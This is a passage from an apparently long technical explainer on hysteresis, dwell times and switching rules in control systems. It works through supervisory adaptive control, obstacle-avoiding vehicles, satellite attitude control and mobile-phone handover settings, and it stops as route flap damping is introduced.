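The supervisor connects the controller designed for the model that has predicted best. Engineers call this certainty equivalence, because the supervisor treats that model as if it were certainly correct. The process can remain stable even if the model is wrong.

Take a process in which y changes at the rate a·y + u, where u is the command and a is either 1 or 3. The controller for a = 1 sets u = −2y, and the controller for a = 3 sets u = −4y. Each controller, applied to its own model, makes y change at the rate −y, so y decays. To keep the arithmetic short, the models predict the rate of change, both scores start at 1 with no forgetting, and y starts at 0.1.

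Suppose a is 3 and the supervisor starts with the controller for 1. Then y grows at the rate 3y − 2y = y. The model for 1 predicts a rate of −y, so its error is 2y, while the model for 3 has no error. With a 10 per cent margin, the supervisor switches after 0.9 seconds, when y is about 0.24.

Now suppose a is 1 and the supervisor starts with the controller for 3. The process decays at the rate −3y, faster than the designer intended. The model for 3 is again wrong by 2y, but y is shrinking toward zero, so the score never rises above 1.007. The supervisor therefore keeps the wrong controller permanently, which does no harm.

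The general argument has the same form. Every controller stabilises its own model, and the prediction error is the only difference between that model and the process. If the error stays small, the process behaves like the model and settles. If the controller is failing, the error must grow, and the score grows with it. Hespanha and colleagues can therefore reduce the question to the loops formed by each model and its own controller, treating the prediction error as an outside disturbance. Each loop is stable, but the supervisor switches between them, and switching between stable loops can make the whole system unstable.

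### Two stable systems that are unstable together

A standard example has two systems, each with two variables:

- System A: x₁ changes at the rate −x₁ + 10x₂, and x₂ at the rate −100x₁ − x₂.
- System B: x₁ changes at the rate −x₁ + 100x₂, and x₂ at the rate −10x₁ − x₂.

Left alone, each spirals in towards zero, and its oscillations shrink by 63 per cent every second. A quarter of a turn takes 0.05 seconds in both. Now start at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 with system A, and switch after every quarter turn:

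| Time (seconds) | x₁ | x₂ | Next system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | A |
| 0.05 | 0 | −3.0 | B |
| 0.10 | −9.1 | 0 | A |
| 0.15 | 0 | 27 | B |
| 0.20 | 82 | 0 | A |

The state grows 82-fold in a fifth of a second. System A moves along tall, narrow ellipses and system B along low, wide ones. Each switch happens at the far end of one ellipse, which puts the state on a much larger ellipse of the other system. The state naturally shrinks by only 5 per cent in 0.05 seconds, too little to offset this growth.

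Longer stays in each system give the shrinkage time to outweigh the growth. To find how long the stays must be, engineers use a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that is zero at rest and falls steadily as the system settles. For system A, 10x₁² + x₂² works, and for B, x₁² + 10x₂². Each falls at a rate of 2 per second (by a factor of e² every second) while its own system is running. At a switch, engineers change from one function to the other, and the value can jump by a factor of at most 10.

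### Average dwell time

These two numbers determine how slow the switching must be. Let λ₀ (here 2) be the exponential rate at which every Lyapunov function falls while its system runs, and μ (here 10) the largest factor by which the value can jump at a switch. With a fixed dwell time τ, the value is multiplied by e^(−λ₀τ) between switches and by at most μ at each switch. It shrinks overall if τ is greater than ln(μ)/λ₀, which is 1.15 seconds for systems A and B.

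The limit is nearly exact in this case. Switching every 23 quarter turns (1.14 seconds) still makes the state grow by about 1 per cent per switch, but switching every 25 (1.24 seconds) makes it shrink.

Hysteresis doesn't guarantee any minimum time between two particular switches. In 1999 Hespanha and Morse, in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*, showed that a weaker property is enough. Switching has an average dwell time τ if the number of switches N between any two times t₀ and t satisfies

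N ≤ N₀ + (t − t₀)/τ.

The constant N₀, called the chatter bound, allows bursts of switches. With τ = 10 seconds and N₀ = 5, at most 11 switches can occur in a minute, and some of them may occur in quick succession. A fixed dwell time is the special case N₀ = 1.

Hespanha and Morse proved that a large enough τ makes switching among stable linear systems stable for any chatter bound. Vu, Chatterjee and Liberzon, in *ISS of Switched Systems and Applications to Switching Adaptive Control*, state the threshold explicitly as τ > ln(μ)/λ₀ and extend the result to nonlinear systems with disturbances. Without disturbances, the core of the proof is one line. After N switches in time T, the Lyapunov value is at most

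μᴺ · e^(−λ₀T) ≤ μ^(N₀) · e^((ln(μ)/τ − λ₀)T)

times its starting value. If τ exceeds ln(μ)/λ₀, the exponent is negative and the state dies away. N₀ affects only the constant in front, though that constant can be large. For systems A and B, a chatter bound of 5 allows the Lyapunov value to grow by a factor of 100,000, and the state by a factor of about 300, before it decays.

If μ is 1, the same Lyapunov function works for every system, ln(μ) is zero, and the supervisor can switch arbitrarily fast. Landau and colleagues aimed for this on the pulley machine by giving every matched loop the same poles, which determine how quickly a response dies out and how fast it oscillates. Equal poles are not enough in general, because systems A and B also have equal poles.

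### When noise never stops

If there is no noise and the bank contains the right model, switching eventually stops and the final closed loop is stable by design. Earlier proofs for hysteresis switching relied on the switching stopping. Persistent noise can keep the supervisor switching forever, and Hespanha and Morse gave what they believed was the first analysis that did not require switching to stop.

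It starts from the ceiling on the number of switches, 1 + m + (m/ln(1 + h)) · ln(ratio of scores), for m candidates and a margin h. With forgetting, the ceiling applies to the rescaled scores, each multiplied by e^(λt). Suppose the right model's error never exceeds E. Its score then never exceeds c + E²/λ, apart from the effect of its starting value, and no score is ever below c. The ratio of rescaled scores between t₀ and t is therefore at most

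(1 + E²/(λc)) · e^(λ(t−t₀)).

The logarithm turns the exponential into λ(t − t₀), so the ceiling becomes a constant plus mλ(t − t₀)/ln(1 + h). This has the form of the definition above, with

τ = ln(1 + h)/(mλ).

Three candidates, a 10 per cent margin and a forgetting rate of 0.01 per second give an average dwell time of at least 3.2 seconds. (Hespanha and colleagues write the forgetting rate as 2λ, which puts an extra 2 in their denominator.) The noise level E appears only in the chatter bound, not in τ, so a designer can choose h and λ without knowing how strong the noise will be.

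The two halves of the argument now fit together. The scores weight errors by e^(λt), so the loops must settle faster than the scores forget, and Vu and colleagues require

ln(1 + h)/(mλ) > ln(μ)/(λ₀ − λ).

If systems A and B were the loops of a two-controller bank, this would set a limit on how fast the supervisor may forget:

| Margin | Highest forgetting rate (per second) | Shortest half-life of an old error |
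|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0043 | 161 seconds |
| 10% | 0.041 | 17 seconds |
| 50% | 0.16 | 4.3 seconds |
| 100% | 0.26 | 2.6 seconds |

A wider margin allows a shorter memory, and for small margins the trade-off is almost proportional. Hespanha and colleagues mention another technique, by Morse, that removes the restriction on h and λ for linear processes.

The guarantee only weakly limits how large the signals can become. Vu and colleagues give an example in which y changes at the rate y² + p·u + d, where d is a disturbance of up to 10 and p is −2, −1, 1 or 2. Even the direction in which the command u pushes y is unknown. Their μ is 39,400 and their λ₀ is 1, so the average dwell time must exceed 10.6 seconds. A margin of 2 per cent and a forgetting rate of 0.0002 guarantee an average dwell time of 24.8 seconds. In the simulation, which lasts 1.5 seconds, y stays between −4 and 8.

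But the chatter bound N₀ for these settings is about 6,500 switches, and the bound on the state contains μ to the power N₀ + 1, a number with nearly 30,000 digits. The proof establishes that y stays finite, a real achievement for a process that can grow without bound, but it gives no useful idea of how large y might get.

### Holding a failing controller in place

A fixed dwell time of 11 seconds would also meet the stability condition in that example, but y could reach infinity during that time. If p is really 1 and the supervisor connects the controller for −1, which sets u = y + y² + y³, then y changes at the rate y(1 + y)² even without a disturbance. Starting from 1, y reaches infinity in 0.19 seconds, more than ten seconds before the supervisor is allowed to switch.

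Hysteresis sets no such waiting period, so the supervisor can switch as soon as the failing model's errors exceed another model's by the hysteresis margin. This is why Hespanha and colleagues turned away from fixed dwell times, especially for nonlinear processes, which can reach infinity before the dwell time ends. A fixed dwell time can still give a proof of stability for a linear process, which can't reach infinity in a finite time, but the controller in use may perform unacceptably before the next switch is due.

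### Three controllers on a boat

An early trial on the water used the same percentage rule with a different kind of score. In *Supervisory Switching Control of an Unmanned Surface Vehicle*, Ivan Bertaska and Karl von Ellenrieder of Florida Atlantic University fitted a 4.9-metre catamaran with three controllers, one for travelling between places, one for holding a position and heading, and one for reversing. The boat's two propellers can pivot 45 degrees either way, but only the position-holding controller pivoted them.

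The computer scored each controller by simulation instead of using a multi-estimator. It simulated the boat under that controller for a short time ahead, starting from the boat's present position, and added up the squared errors in position and heading. It then combined this forecast with earlier ones, giving recent ones more weight. The score therefore measured how well the controller was likely to do, rather than how well a model had predicted.

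The course, on a lake in Florida with mild wind, waves and current, had five parts. The boat had to hold its position facing east for 30 seconds, travel 80 metres east, hold again facing west, return at 1 metre per second, and hold once more. Bertaska and von Ellenrieder ran it four times with switching and up to four times with each controller alone. These are the averages of the squared errors, added up over the course:

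| Controller | Position error | Heading error |
|---|---|---|
| Switching among all three | 1,142 | 98,663 |
| Travelling only | 1,255 | 951,679 |
| Holding only | 5,900 | 242,036 |
| Reversing only | 51,207 | 6,210,014 |

Switching beat the best single controller by 9 per cent in position and 59 per cent in heading, and no single controller was best at both. The supervisor also used the controllers in some ways that would suit a human pilot. About 70 metres into the eastward leg, it used the reversing controller to brake. While holding position, it backed into place with the reversing controller, pulled forward with the travelling one, and corrected sideways drift with the third controller.

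With so few runs, the 9 per cent could be luck, but the difference in heading is much harder to explain that way. The runs compare switching with not switching, so they support the bank of controllers more than they support the margin. Testing hysteresis would have needed a run with the margin set to zero. The stability theory does not cover the boat, because the scores can fall when forecasts improve.

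### How long the search takes

Classical supervisory control guarantees that the process will eventually be stabilized. In *Finite-Time Analysis of Supervisory Switching Control via Graph-Structured Model Evaluation*, Sun and Jadbabaie (2026) bound the number of steps this takes. They consider linear processes with Gaussian noise and a bank of N controllers, some of which may make the process unstable, and assume that the bank contains the exact model.

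Their supervisor runs one controller per fixed-length episode and adds a small random signal to the commands. A correct model accounts for the signal's effect on the output, so its prediction error is uncorrelated with the signal. A wrong model's error is either correlated with the signal or too large to be noise. The computer first reconstructs the state of the process from the measurements, so that earlier controllers don't distort the test. The episodes are long enough for each test to be right with a chosen high probability, even while the process is unstable.

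One episode can often test many models at once, but not always all of them, because some pairings of model and controller would amplify the noise enough to hide the evidence. The search takes a number of steps proportional to α times a power of the logarithm of N, where N is the number of candidates and α is the size of the largest group of candidates in which no controller's run can test another member's model. α ranges from 1, when every run tests every model, to N, when each run tests only its own. With high probability, the supervisor then commits to the right controller. The total squared state, including during the search, stays within a constant multiple of the total noise and random input.

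Every candidate controller starts with a weight of 1 and loses a fraction of it whenever its model fails a test. Before each episode the supervisor draws a controller at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights. The rule has no hysteresis margin, and a controller that has just been running has no advantage over another of equal weight. The fixed episodes prevent chattering, much as a dwell time would. At the end the supervisor commits to the controller it has used most, and the guarantee assumes that the process doesn't change after that.

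An appendix reports a simulated test of the method on a benchmark with 21 controllers, for gains from 1 to about 38. Every controller except the right one makes the process unstable. The true gain was the highest, and each method started with the controller for the lowest. The output peaked at about 3,300 with the new method, 6,600 with an earlier method by the same authors, and 10,000 with classical supervision. The earlier method, which tests one model per episode, also caused a second disturbance at around 15 seconds, when it tried all the other controllers again.

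The classical supervisor in this comparison used a dwell time of 0.2 seconds and no hysteresis, so the benchmark did not test how a hysteresis margin would perform. The new method could also abandon a controller mid-episode as soon as its model failed, while the classical one had to wait. Sun and Jadbabaie give this as one reason for the smaller peak. They tuned all three methods for this one scenario, and the new one removed weight 160 times faster than in their theorem. If every test is correct, the right controller has an even chance of being selected after three episodes at the simulated rate, compared with about 485 at the theorem's rate.

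### When no model is right

All these guarantees need a model in the bank that is right or nearly so. Hespanha and colleagues allow for a small mismatch, but how small it must be depends on how far from rest the process starts. With a larger mismatch, certainty equivalence can fail altogether. The controller that would stabilise the process may be paired with a model that predicts badly, while a model that predicts slightly better is paired with a controller that fails. The supervisor then ranks the failing controller higher. Stefanovic and Safonov (2008) call this model-mismatch instability in *Safe Adaptive Switching Control*.

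Unfalsified control, which Michael Safonov and others developed, avoids the problem by scoring controllers directly, without models. For each controller, it uses the recorded commands and measurements to work out what target would have made the controller issue exactly those commands. If the controller had been connected and had received that target, the process would have behaved as it did. The recorded data can therefore be used to assess how the controller would have performed with that target, even if it has never been in use.

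For example, in the earlier process with a = 3, the two controllers, written with a target r, are u = 2(r − y) and u = 4(r − y). The first is running with a target of zero, so u is −2y and y is growing. For the second to issue the same command, its target would have had to be y/2. The output would then have been twice the target, which is poor tracking but bounded relative to the target. The first controller's target is zero, yet the output grows without limit. The data therefore falsify the first controller but not the second, and this test does not require knowing a.

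A suitable score for each controller is the largest ratio so far of the total squared output to the total squared target, with a small constant added to the target's total to avoid dividing by zero. This score can't fall because it is a running maximum, and if some controller can stabilise the process, its score stays bounded. With these two conditions, a finite bank and a positive margin, hysteresis switching must end.

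It remains to show that the last controller works. Stefanovic and Safonov do this using a property called cost-detectability, which means that any instability of the controller in use can be detected from the score without a model. Since the last controller's score stays bounded, the process must be stable. *Cost-detectability and Stability of Adaptive Control Systems*, by Wang, Paul and colleagues, gives conditions for cost-detectability that concern only the candidate controllers, so a designer can check them without knowing the process. *Safe Adaptive Switching Through Infinite Controller Set*, by Stefanovic, Paul and Safonov, extends the approach to a continuum of controllers.

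Dehghani, Anderson and Lanzon (2007) call the absence of any prior assumption about the process a "celebrated property" of the method. The method still assumes that at least one candidate can stabilise the process, which a designer who knows nothing about the process can't check. The supervisor may also have to connect several bad controllers before it finds a good one. Sun and Jadbabaie note that later work has improved the tests for spotting destabilising controllers in advance, but that unfalsified control, like classical supervision, still guarantees no time limit on the search.

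## Overlapping regions: when position decides which controller acts

In some systems the process is known and the best controller depends only on where the system is now, so the supervisor doesn't have to learn from past errors which controller to use, as it does in adaptive control. Efimov, Panteley and Loría (2009), in *Robust output stabilization*, assign a different controller to each range of output sizes. One controller can then reduce a large error quickly, and another can avoid overshooting near the target. Such a system can chatter at the edge of a range, as a thermostat does at a single threshold. For some tasks, moreover, no memoryless rule works reliably from every starting point.

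### A vehicle and a dividing line

In *Hysteresis-Based RL*, de Priester, Sanfelice and van de Wouw (2022) simulated a vehicle that has to get past an obstacle straight ahead and can pass it on either side. The vehicle moves forward at a constant speed of 1 and sideways at up to 1 in either direction. They trained its controller by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself to earn more of a numerical reward. The reward was the same on both sides of the obstacle. The trained controller steered left from positions left of the centre line and right from positions right of it.

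With errors of 0.1 in the measured position, vehicles that started 0.15 to either side of the centre line still passed the obstacle, but one that started on the line crashed into it. When the vehicle is slightly left of the line, an error can put its measured position on the right, so it steers right, back towards the line. Once it has crossed, the opposite error sends it back, and it keeps moving forward until it hits the obstacle.

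Measurement errors hold the vehicle on course for the obstacle only if they keep favouring the wrong side of the line. Suppose the vehicle starts on the line and moves 0.05 sideways at each update. Errors that alternate between +0.1 and −0.1 reverse its direction every time, so it never gets more than 0.05 from the line. If each error is random, anywhere between −0.1 and 0.1, the vehicle gets clear after fewer than three updates on average, because the measured side is more often correct the farther it strays. Random noise in this simple model therefore mostly causes delay.

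### Why a continuous rule fails somewhere

Smoothing the jump at the centre line doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the steering command varies smoothly with position, so that a tiny change in the starting point changes the route only slightly. Starts far to the left pass the obstacle on the left, and starts far to the right pass it on the right. If one start clears the obstacle on either side, its close neighbours clear it on the same side. The outcome therefore can't switch directly from left to right as the start moves gradually across. From at least one start in between, the vehicle must hit the obstacle or stop in front of it. *N-dimensional Convex Obstacle Avoidance using Hybrid Feedback Control (Extended version)* (2024) accordingly describes continuous rules as reaching the target, at best, from almost every starting point.

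A robot experiment in *Manipulate by Seeing* (2023) shows a cruder form of this failure. The robot had to push a block past an obstacle, and it was trained on 100 demonstrations, half going left and half going right. A controller trained to imitate them predicted the average action and pushed the block straight into the obstacle. Another controller, which used a learned measure of distance to the goal, pushed the block around it.

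If only a few isolated starting points are bad, a vehicle will almost never start exactly at one. But *Hybrid Set-Seeking Systems* (2025) points out that even arbitrarily small noise can enlarge these points into a region that the vehicle has a real chance of entering.

A sudden jump at the dividing line has the same weakness. *Robust hybrid controllers for continuous-time systems with applications to obstacle avoidance* (Sanfelice, Messina and colleagues, 2006) proves this for any maximum error, however small. If the vehicle starts within that maximum error's distance of the line, some sequence of errors within the maximum can keep it that close until it is too late to avoid the obstacle. A better sensor narrows the dangerous strip around the line but can't remove it. The theorem doesn't show that such errors are likely.

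### Two regions and a remembered side

Overlapping the two regions solves this problem. The left region extends a distance b to the right of the centre line, and the right region extends the same distance to the left. The controller stores the current side and changes it only when the measured position leaves that side's region. On the centre line, the vehicle may go left or right depending on the stored side, just as a thermostat at 20 °C may be on or off.

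The overlap is 2b wide, so when the vehicle is in the middle, an error must reach b to place it across either edge. If errors are always smaller than b, the vehicle can switch from left to right only when it is truly right of the centre line. It then steers farther right, so errors alone can't switch it back. The overlap must therefore be more than twice the largest error, and *Eureka* uses the same condition in its count of switches.

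De Priester and colleagues state a weaker condition, that the overlap must be wider than the size of the error. Their vehicle's overlap was at least 0.11 wide, and the errors were 0.1. If the overlap were only 0.11 wide, alternating errors could still cross both edges from the middle. All the vehicles they tested with hysteresis got past the obstacle under the same errors that had caused the crash, but the tests set only a lower limit on the width.

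Inside the overlap, the vehicle may take the longer route. If it is 0.05 right of centre and passes a symmetrical obstacle on the left, it has to move 0.1 farther sideways than if it had gone right. This extra distance is at most the width of the overlap. A noisier sensor requires a wider overlap, which allows longer detours.

### Turning a satellite

The second standard problem is turning a rigid body, such as a satellite, to a target attitude (its orientation in space). There is no obstacle, but a continuous controller can still get stuck. A continuous rule for turning a pointer on a dial must turn it clockwise from one side of the target and anticlockwise from the other, so the command passes through zero somewhere on the far side of the dial, and the pointer can stay there. For rotations in three dimensions, according to *Hybrid Feedback for Global Tracking on Matrix Lie Groups SO(3)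 and SE(3)* (2020), any smooth energy-like function of attitude has zero slope at no fewer than four attitudes. One can be the target, but at the others a controller that follows the slope gives no command.

Mayhew, Sanfelice and Teel, in *Robust Global Asymptotic Attitude Stabilization of a Rigid Body*, describe attitude with a unit quaternion, a set of four numbers whose squares add up to 1. When the body is rotated by an angle θ from the target, the first number, η, is cos(θ/2), and the other three give the axis of rotation, multiplied by sin(θ/2). A turn of 190 degrees one way produces the same attitude as a turn of 170 degrees the other way, but the signs of all four numbers are reversed. Every attitude therefore has two quaternions, and those for the target have η = 1 and η = −1.

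A controller that drives η only to 1 may turn a body that is almost at the target through nearly a full circle. Engineers call this unwinding. A controller that always turns the body the shorter way avoids it, but reverses direction at η = 0, where the body is 180 degrees from the target, so noise there can make it chatter.

Mayhew and colleagues store a number h, either 1 or −1, for the quaternion the controller is aiming for. Each choice has an energy-like function that serves as its score:

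V(h) = 2(1 − hη).

This function is 0 at the chosen quaternion and 4 at the other one. The controller changes h when hη falls to −δ, where δ is a constant between 0 and 1. At that point the current function is 2(1 + δ) and the other is 2(1 − δ). The controller therefore changes mode when the current function exceeds the other by an additive margin of 4δ.

The proof that switching stops relies here on the incumbent's score falling for as long as its controller runs, whereas in adaptive control it relies on scores that never fall. After a switch, the new incumbent's score is at most 2(1 − δ), so without noise it can't reach 2(1 + δ), and there is no second switch.

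That argument assumes the controller sets the turning speed directly. A real satellite has momentum, and its controller sets a torque. Mayhew and colleagues therefore multiply V by a constant c and add the body's kinetic energy. This total never rises between switches and drops by at least 4cδ at each switch, so the number of switches can't exceed the initial total divided by 4cδ. In their simulation, c is 0.5, δ is 0.45, and the body starts at rest, 180 degrees from the target. The total starts at 1 and each switch removes at least 0.9, so without noise at most one switch can occur.

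They ran this simulation with random errors in the measured attitude and set δ larger than the errors. These errors had no visible effect on the controller with hysteresis. With δ set to zero, the controller responded about 5 seconds later and used more energy. It chattered so much that they plotted a smoothed version of h. As in the vehicle calculation, random errors delayed the choice but did not prevent it.

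The constant δ is also the largest error in η that the rule can tolerate, and it determines how long a detour the controller may take:

| δ | Longest turn the controller may keep to | Shorter turn available |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 180° | 180° |
| 0.1 | 191° | 169° |
| 0.2 | 203° | 157° |
| 0.45 | 233° | 127° |
| 0.9 | 308° | 52° |

If δ is 1 or more, the controller never changes direction and unwinding returns.

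The longer way may still be better if the body is already spinning in that direction. In a second design, Mayhew and colleagues add the spin to the switching condition, which in effect predicts whether η is moving towards the current goal. If it is, the controller is less likely to switch.

### A percentage margin for several destinations

Sanfelice and colleagues' rule works for any number of controllers and uses a multiplicative margin. Each controller has its own energy-like function, and the supervisor must switch when the current controller's function exceeds μ times the smallest value among them.

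One of their examples is a robot arm that carries objects to either of two destinations, 1 unit to the left and right of the middle. If μ is 2 and the function is the squared distance to each destination, an arm heading left must change course when it is more than 0.17 units to the right of the middle. The supervisor may switch earlier, once the ratio reaches 1.3, about 0.07 units to the right of the middle. Between the two ratios it may either stay or switch, so a small measurement error never leaves it without a permitted action.

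### Systems that move randomly

Noise can affect the motion as well as the measurements. *Stabilization of jump-diffusion stochastic differential equations by hysteresis switching* covers noise in the motion, including sudden jumps, and assumes that the supervisor receives the exact state. Far from the target, the supervisor compares how fast each controller is expected to reduce an energy-like function. The active controller stays as long as its rate is more than a chosen fraction of the best available rate. With a fraction of 0.8, a controller that reduces the function by 9 units per second stays even if another would reduce it by 10, but is replaced if its rate falls to 8. No single controller has to work everywhere, as long as at least one makes progress from each position.

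Near the target there are two regions, one inside the other. A designated controller takes over when the system enters the inner region and keeps control until the system leaves the outer one. The proof that switching stops has three steps:

1. Under the designated controller, the expected energy never rises. In the inner region the energy is at most a fraction α of its lowest value on the outer boundary, where α is less than 1. The chance of ever leaving the outer region is therefore at most α.
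2. If the system does leave, the other controllers bring it back to the inner region in a finite time with probability one.
3. The chance of leaving at least n times is therefore at most αⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows.

Switching therefore ends with probability one, and the designated controller then stays on and brings the system to the target. The theorem sets no upper limit on the number of switches, but if α is 0.5, the chance of ten or more exits is below 0.1 per cent.

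The assumptions are restrictive. The random disturbances must vanish at the target, which rules out a satellite that vibrates constantly. The sudden jumps also must not carry the system out of the current controller's region.

### Adding an overlap to learned controllers

The method in de Priester and colleagues creates the overlap from a controller that has already learned the task:

1. Train one controller in the usual way.
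2. Find the critical points, where neighbouring starts lead in opposite directions.
3. Divide the space at those points. Simulate each side backwards in time to extend its region across the division.
4. Train a separate controller for each extended region, starting from the original one.
5. Store which controller is in use, and switch only when the system leaves its region.

The test used a point that moves around a circle towards a target at angle 0. The critical point is on the far side, at 180 degrees. Simulating backwards for half a second produced an overlap of about 47 degrees, far more than twice the measurement error of about 6 degrees. The original controller got stuck at the far side, while the new pair reached the target. The extra training is no more demanding than the original training, because neither new controller has to learn a sudden reversal.

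*MultiHyRL* (de Priester, Bell and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to a vehicle that uses a small overhead image to steer among many obstacles. The controller stores which obstacle it is avoiding and on which side. Training requires only one obstacle, because a change of coordinates applies the result to the others. The obstacles must be far enough apart that the vehicle never sees two at once.

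The tests used courses with eight and ten obstacles and four noise settings: none, position errors of 0.2, heading errors of 0.3 radians, and smaller errors in both. The ordinary controller got stuck in front of an obstacle from a few starting points even without noise, as expected from the argument about continuous rules, and from many more with noise. With hysteresis, the vehicle reached the target from every starting point tested, though without noise its path was usually slightly longer than with the ordinary controller. The errors changed sign at every update, so the tests used an adversarial pattern rather than ordinary sensor noise.

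These methods require finding the critical points first. *A Timer-Based Hybrid Supervisor for Robust, Chatter-Free Policy Switching* (De Priester and Sanfelice, 2025) avoids this with a dwell time that changes with the situation. Each controller has a learned estimate of its future reward. After a switch, the supervisor simulates the new controller and finds when another controller's estimate would exceed the new one's by a set percentage. It allows no further switch until then, or until a maximum wait has passed.

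They tested it with four possible targets, a margin of 15 per cent, a maximum wait of half a second, and position errors of 0.1. A memoryless supervisor chattered, and from at least one starting point it did so even without noise. A fixed wait of half a second left some runs trapped between regions, but the predicted wait brought every run to a target.

Their theorem guarantees tolerance of some error greater than zero, which may be small. In a simpler example, where a point on a line has targets at −1 and 1, the supervisor tolerated alternating errors of 0.3. But errors of that size, timed to be wrong at every decision, could keep the point swinging between about −0.25 and 0.25, because the margin applies only to the forecast and any lead triggers a switch once the wait is over. De Priester and Sanfelice also warn that a large margin and a long maximum wait can together keep a worse controller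 in use.

Several later designs use two thresholds to decide when a learned controller acts. In *Extreme Motion Generation via Hybrid Null-Space Control for Straight-Line Path Following* (2026), a learned controller moves a robot arm until a measure of closeness to the joint limits reaches 0.98. A classical controller then takes over until the measure falls below 0.94. *Complex Aircraft Maneuvering using Reinforcement-Learning-Augmented Sliding Mode-Based Control* (2026) uses two thresholds for an aircraft's tracking error, and the gap between them guarantees a minimum time between switches, as with the thermostat.

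Two studies compare learned systems with and without hysteresis. In *Vision-based Goal-Reaching Control for Mobile Robots Using a Hierarchical Learning Framework* (2026), removing hysteresis made a mobile robot reverse its heading more often. In *RSCA*, Li reports that hysteresis reduced chattering between quick reactions and slower planning by 96 per cent in noisy simulations.

A switching region can also be too small for the system to reach. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026) describes a cart that must swing a pendulum upright with one controller and balance it with another. In one laboratory run, the pendulum swung for 200 seconds without entering the region where the balancing controller takes over.

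Training can sometimes reduce chattering without any stored choice. In *Differentiable Hybrid-Action Neural Feedback Control for District Heating Networks* (2026), a learned controller for a heating network operated close to its decision boundaries and switched an electric boiler's power excessively. Multiplying the switching penalty by 100 did not stop this. A second controller, trained with random changes to its action preferences, switched less at the same overall cost. Near a boundary, those changes often altered the action and incurred penalties, so training favoured policies that stayed farther from the boundaries.

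## Waiting times and unequal thresholds in working systems

A system that uses only a margin will switch whenever a rival gets far enough ahead, even if the lead comes from a single bad reading. Many working systems therefore add a timer, which starts when the rival's lead exceeds the margin and resets if the lead drops below it. The system switches only when the timer runs out, so a large but brief lead doesn't cause a switch.

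Suppose noise puts a rival past the margin in one reading out of ten, and the readings are independent. Requiring four such readings in a row cuts the chance of a false switch to one in 10,000. Real noise often lasts for several readings, which makes the timer less effective than this.

A dwell time, as in supervisory control, starts at the last switch. Once it has passed, one bad reading can cause another switch. A timer that starts when a rival takes the lead prevents such switches, but it also delays every justified switch by its full length, even when the incumbent is failing.

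### Handover between phone cells

A moving phone repeatedly switches from one cell, the area served by one antenna, to another. The cells are the candidates, and each cell's score is the strength of its signal at the phone, so higher is better. The standards body 3GPP defines several events that a phone reports to the network, which then decides whether to move the phone to another cell, a change called a handover. The most important is event A3, which Ghoshal, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Handover Configurations in Operational 5G Networks*, found caused 60 to 70 per cent of handovers on the three major US networks.

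*Enabling AI-Native Mobility in 6G* (2026) gives the conditions that start and cancel the event:

- start: neighbour's signal > current cell's signal + offset + hysteresis;
- cancel: neighbour's signal < current cell's signal + offset − hysteresis.

When the first condition becomes true, the phone starts a timer called time-to-trigger. If the timer runs out before the second condition becomes true, the phone sends its report.

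Signal strength is measured in decibels, and an increase of 3 decibels doubles the power. With an offset of 3 decibels and a hysteresis of 1, the neighbouring cell must lead by their sum, 4 decibels, to start the timer, which keeps running until the lead drops below 2. The parameter that 3GPP calls hysteresis therefore stops small dips from resetting the timer. If both cells use the same settings, the old cell must later lead by 4 decibels before the phone switches back.

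Settings that are too quick cause "ping-pongs", in which the phone returns to its old cell almost immediately, wasting two handovers. With settings that are too slow, the phone stays with a fading cell until the connection drops. *Data-Driven Cellular Mobility Management via Bayesian Optimization and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) measured both problems in a simulation of phones moving at walking pace along five London streets. The fast and slow settings are two extremes 3GPP suggests for simulations. In the third row, an optimisation program chose the settings for each of the 30 cells separately.

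| Setting | Offset | Timer | Ping-pongs | Dropped links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | −1 dB | 40 ms | 75.3% | 0% |
| Slow | 3 dB | 480 ms | 48.8% | 7.4% |
| Tuned for each cell | −1 to 3 dB | 40 to 480 ms | 56.4% | 0% |

The percentages are shares of handovers, and a ping-pong is a return within one second. The fast setting has a negative offset, so with no hysteresis added it switches more readily than a memoryless rule. When two cells' signals are within 1 decibel of each other, each cell qualifies to replace the other, and the phone can switch back and forth for as long as the signals stay that close. The slow setting removes about a third of the ping-pongs but drops a link in about one in 14 handovers. Tuning each cell removes a quarter of the ping-pongs and drops no links.

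The result depends on what the program minimises. When it minimised failed handovers instead of dropped links, no handover failed, but 4.8 per cent of links still dropped. The program could avoid a recorded failure by postponing the handover, which left the phone on a weak cell for too long.

The right timer setting also depends on speed. In 480 milliseconds a pedestrian walks 40 centimetres, while a car at 60 kilometres an hour travels 8 metres and may leave the cell's good coverage. In *Data-Driven Design of 3GPP Handover Parameters with Bayesian Optimization and Transfer Learning* (2025), Benzaghta, Ammar and colleagues found that settings tuned for 3 kilometres an hour produced eight times as many ping-pongs at 30 kilometres an hour.

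The evidence from real networks is less clear. Ghoshal and colleagues drove more than 15,000 kilometres across the United States between 2022 and 2024 and recorded 48,426 handovers. Among the handovers triggered by event A3, 25 per cent of Verizon's were ping-pongs, compared with 15 to 16 per cent for AT&T and T-Mobile. They counted any return within 15 seconds as a ping-pong, so these figures are not comparable with the simulated ones. Verizon mostly used a timer of 256 milliseconds, while the other two mostly used 640. The shorter timer could explain Verizon's higher rate, but Verizon also had the weakest 5G signal.

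Comparisons within one network are more informative. On T-Mobile and Verizon, longer timers went with fewer ping-pongs. On AT&T, a setting with half the usual margin and half the usual timer did about as well as the usual one, perhaps because the company used it in different places. Another event, A5, compares each cell with its own fixed threshold. Among T-Mobile's A5 handovers, 16.3 per cent were ping-pongs with a 320-millisecond timer and about 5 per cent with a 640-millisecond timer. The setting with the shorter timer also required the strongest signal from the new cell, so a stricter threshold did not make up for the shorter wait.

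A margin or timer cannot correct a score that ranks the options poorly. For example, most handovers between cells of the same generation gave the phone a stronger signal, but Ghoshal and colleagues found that 40 to 50 per cent of them reduced its data speed.

### Route flap damping

The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks. Their routers use the Border Gateway Protocol to announce which blocks of addresses they can reach and to withdraw routes that fail. A link that keeps failing and recovering makes its route "flap", and every router that receives an update has to recalculate its routes. In the mid-1990s this overloaded many routers, so manufacturers added route flap damping, which makes a router ignore an unstable route for a while.

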